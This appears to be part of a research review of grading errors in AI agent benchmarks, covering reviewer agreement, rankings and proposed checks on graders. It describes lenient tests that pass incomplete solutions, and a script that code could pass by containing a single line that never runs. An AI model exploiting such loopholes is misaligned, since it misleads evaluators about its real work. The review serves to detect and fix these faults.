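Some of the broken tasks made the benchmark harder because they had hidden requirements or needlessly strict tests, while others made it easier because their tests were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The best models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

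The three reviews relied on quite different amounts of human judgment:

| Review | Question | Reviewers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Ma and colleagues | Was the failure verdict wrong, and why? | Two language models for all 150 episodes, two groups of people for 104 | Between the groups of people: 85.6%, kappa 0.59 |
| Zanoli and colleagues | Was the agent or the benchmark at fault? | One engineer for all 660 columns, three annotators for 50 | Among the three: 94.7%, kappa 0.85 |
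| Zanoli and colleagues | Is the agent's column equivalent to the reference? | Three engineers for 50 columns | Unanimous on 86%, kappa 0.66 |
| Zanoli and colleagues | What should the disputed column contain? | Three engineers for 30 columns | 57.8% on average |
| OpenAI | Is the task broken, and how? | Five engineers for each flagged task | 74% overlap with the AI-assisted review on the type of fault |

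The 15.3% from the first review is the least certain of these results. People checked every episode on which the two language models disagreed, but 46 of the 150 labels come from the models alone. On the 104 episodes that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one model to 20.2% according to one group of people. The published confidence interval, 10.4% to 22.0%, accounts for chance in which episodes were chosen but not in which reviewers were chosen.

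In ELT-Bench, reviewers agreed well about who was at fault but poorly about the right values for the 30 disputed columns. The three engineers worked from the task description and source data, without the reference answers, and produced three different results for six columns. Zanoli and colleagues dropped those columns rather than replace one doubtful answer with another. OpenAI's 74% compares the five engineers with the AI-assisted review, not with each other.

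Reviews that start from failures can only find graders that are too strict. As evidence that graders can also be too lenient, Liu cites UTBoost, a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that SWE-bench's tests let some wrong solutions pass and that adding tests changed the rankings. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of 82 grading scripts from Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. An AI agent read the scripts to find wrong answers they would accept or right ones they would reject, and running the scripts confirmed such faults in 27 of them. Of the 158 suspected faults that a second AI agent tried and failed to refute, 91 made the grading too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One script checked for certain phrases in the tested agent's code, so the code could pass by including a single line that never ran.

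### Levels change more than order

Some corrections change every score but not the ranking. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the failed episodes of a GPT-5.5 agent that had attempted 165 web tasks in four setups. The corrected scores were 5.5 to 8.5 points higher, but the same setups ranked first and last.

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds coding tests from a company's own software. On two of these tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the work about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, but both graders ranked the agents in the same order. In a separate check, three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts, with one engineer per task, and found 5 wrong. In all five, the grader had failed the agent for missing a detail that the task description left out.

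*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored released results from eight benchmarks. For the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, it used verdicts from stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the typical agent's solutions that had originally passed. At that rate, a score of 79% would fall to 65%. The stricter tests also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose original scores differed.

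The stricter tests reversed eight of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents, but this doesn't show that the tests found the right order. When Dong, Zhan and Hu deleted the same share of passes at random, they also reversed about eight pairs, with a 95% range from 4 to 11. Neighbouring agents were so close that almost any change of this size would have changed their order.

Under the original tests, 23 of the 30 agents were too close to the leader to separate, but under the stricter tests only five were. The errors had affected some agents more than others: the share of rejected solutions ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%. With the stricter results, a buyer could rule out many more agents but still would not know which of the five was best.

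The ranking of agents is most likely to change when an error affects them unequally, as with the judge that changed the winner on AgentRewardBench. HAL's missing grades hurt one scaffold's score and barely affected the other's, and grading every episode reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs of runs that Liu compared. A change in scores that leaves the ranking intact still matters to a shop whose contract sets a minimum served rate.

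### Are the known cases typical?

Researchers don't randomly choose which results to check. Zanoli and colleagues investigated ELT-Bench because its scores looked too low, and Liu could examine HAL only because its records are public. A reanalysis that finds nothing wrong is also less likely to be published. These biases would make errors in published results look more common than they are.

Liu argues that undiscovered errors probably outnumber the known ones. Finding four errors in two well-maintained leaderboards took only a few days. Other leaderboards also start grading when a conversation ends and leave old scores up after updating their graders, which makes further errors likely. Liu acknowledges that this argument is based on how these systems work, not on a survey.

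Some studies have looked at broader samples:

| Study | What was examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ProbeAgent* (2026) | 20 of its own test environments, chosen at random | 1 wrong answer, and 6 environments with either a wrong answer or an unclear output format |
| *VeriCUA* (2026) | 814 recorded episodes from three computer-use benchmarks | An AI verifier contradicted the official label in 81 |
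| *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) | 10 agent benchmarks, chosen to cover different abilities | 7 had flawed ways of judging success |

*ProbeAgent* has the only random sample of the three, but it is small. The Wilson interval is 1% to 24% for its share of wrong answers and about 15% to 52% for all six faulty environments. A contradiction in *VeriCUA* could be the verifier's error as easily as the benchmark's. A benchmark with a flawed way of judging success may still give the right verdict in most episodes.

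The effect on verdicts can be much smaller than the share of faulty tasks suggests. *ProbeAgent* classified 940 failures and attributed only 3.1% to its own test software. That is well below the 15.3% rate of wrong failure verdicts reported by Dong, Ma and colleagues, but the two studies define errors differently, and *ProbeAgent*'s developers were assessing their own work.

These samples show that grading faults are not rare, but they can't be used to estimate what share of published scores is seriously wrong. The shift of almost 29 points in Chen's study shows how large an error can become before anyone notices it, but an error of that size may not be typical.

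### Checks on the grader

Most of the faults in grading software would have been easy to catch. Liu and Chen propose these checks:

| Check | Error it would have revealed |
|---|---|
| Publish the share of episodes that the grader reached | HAL's ungraded episodes |
| Record whether the agent, the customer or the grader took each action | The grader's actions in HAL's records |
| Name the exact version of the grader and tasks behind every score | Comparisons between old and new τ²-bench scores |
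| Publish every verdict that a re-grade changes | The changed order on τ²-bench's airline tasks |
| Stop a re-grade if too many replayed actions give different responses | The collapse of the telecom scores |
| Grade the same finished episode twice and compare the verdicts | The altered database in Chen's study |
| Grade one episode where the agent does nothing and one that follows the reference solution | Chen's near-automatic passes |

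The first check requires reporting one more number, the percentage of episodes that were graded. If HAL had printed "51% graded" beside the Generalist's score, readers would have known that almost half of its episodes might have been recorded as failures only because they weren't graded. But this check would not have helped Chen, whose software graded every episode.

A published list of changed verdicts shows whether an update fixed a few faulty tasks or changed results across the whole benchmark. The τ²-bench developers published scores from before and after the banking update. Since version 2.0, they have also kept results from the old and new versions on separate pages, which discourages readers from comparing them.

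Chen tested a set of eight checks by planting faults in three versions of a grader, two from τ-bench and one written for the study. The checks caught 54 of the 57 planted faults that changed the grader's behavior. The three they missed were the same fault, planted in each version, that hid the grader's own error messages. Chen designed both the checks and the faults, so the checks would probably catch a smaller share of unexpected faults. Chen also couldn't apply the checks to a second benchmark, because its software had no way to reconstruct the correct final state.

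None of these checks would reveal a wrong reference answer or a task description that omits a requirement, because the grader would still give the same verdict twice and the reference solution would still pass. To find those faults, people or AI agents must work out the right answer independently, as the reviewers of ELT-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro did.

### Bounds for missing evidence

Sometimes the saved record is too incomplete for anybody to check a verdict. By Chen's account, Gao and Zhou (2026) deal with this by putting each episode into one of three groups. The stored evidence shows that the agent succeeded, shows that it failed, or leaves the outcome unknown. With P proven successes and U unknown outcomes among N episodes, the success rate lies between

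P / N and (P + U) / N

These bounds work like the ones for contested episodes, with missing evidence in place of disagreement.

Suppose the final state of the database is missing from 40 of the shop's 800 records, and the judge had passed 30 of those episodes. That leaves 570 passes among the other 760 records. Instead of a single pass rate of 75%, the shop can report only a range, from 570 / 800 = 71.25% if all 40 episodes failed to 610 / 800 = 76.25% if they all passed. The shop would have to save better records to narrow this range.

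This range does not include random error or the judge's mistakes in the other 760 episodes. Narrow bounds don't prove that the grading is sound. Gao and Zhou examined 300 records from τ³-bench, a later version of τ²-bench. Only one lacked evidence of the final state, but the score conflicted with the recorded actions in 24.

Evaluators have to save the right evidence before they start grading. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a procedure that records the database before the grader runs the reference solution, which prevents the mix-up Liu found in HAL's records. The procedure also keeps unknown outcomes in the final report. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) adds that the saved records must be the complete set the evaluators committed to, because a favourable selection could fully support the published number. It also points out that no later analysis can distinguish a success from a failure if both leave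 identical records.

Richer records also help reviewers find errors. When Dong, Ma and colleagues removed the screenshots from their episodes, GPT-5.5 detected 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet detected 6 instead of 10.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Outsiders can check a result only if the evaluators say how they produced it. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) say they became interested in disclosure after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for what seemed to be the same model. The reports had used different scaffolds, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to trust after an afternoon of reading.

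One study scored eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks and four on older tests without agents, such as school maths problems. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed each of five things: the version of the benchmark and grader, the scaffold and test environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the others. SWE-bench and GAIA had the lowest scores, at 0.20, and AgentBench had the highest of the agent papers, at 0.70.

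None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its test environment precisely enough for someone else to be sure of using the same one. Several gave only a label that the developers could later attach to different software.

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's comparison, the agent papers scored lower because of the four categories that applied to both groups of papers, especially cost and the version of the benchmark. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the gap is partly due to a fifth category, for scaffolds and environments, which applied only to the agent papers. But by their own figures, the agent papers averaged 0.44 in that category, so leaving it out would lower the papers' overall score slightly, to 0.36.

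One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that another scorer could reasonably change two or three scores. Twelve famous papers are also not a representative sample. The audit covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so later papers that report results on them may disclose more. SWE-bench, for instance, scored low partly because its first paper tested models without an agent scaffold.

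*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a larger audit, found 227 papers that used language models as judges to compare systems. Only 146 (64.3%) named the judge and gave the number of items it had judged. Without both, a reader can't estimate how large a difference would have to be for the comparison to detect it. Language models extracted this information from the papers, and a person checked a sample of 30 without seeing the models' answers.

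Neither audit shows that a poorly documented result is wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions in the twelve papers but no false statements. They recommend that evaluation software automatically save the missing details with every run, so that disclosure doesn't depend on researchers remembering to write them down.
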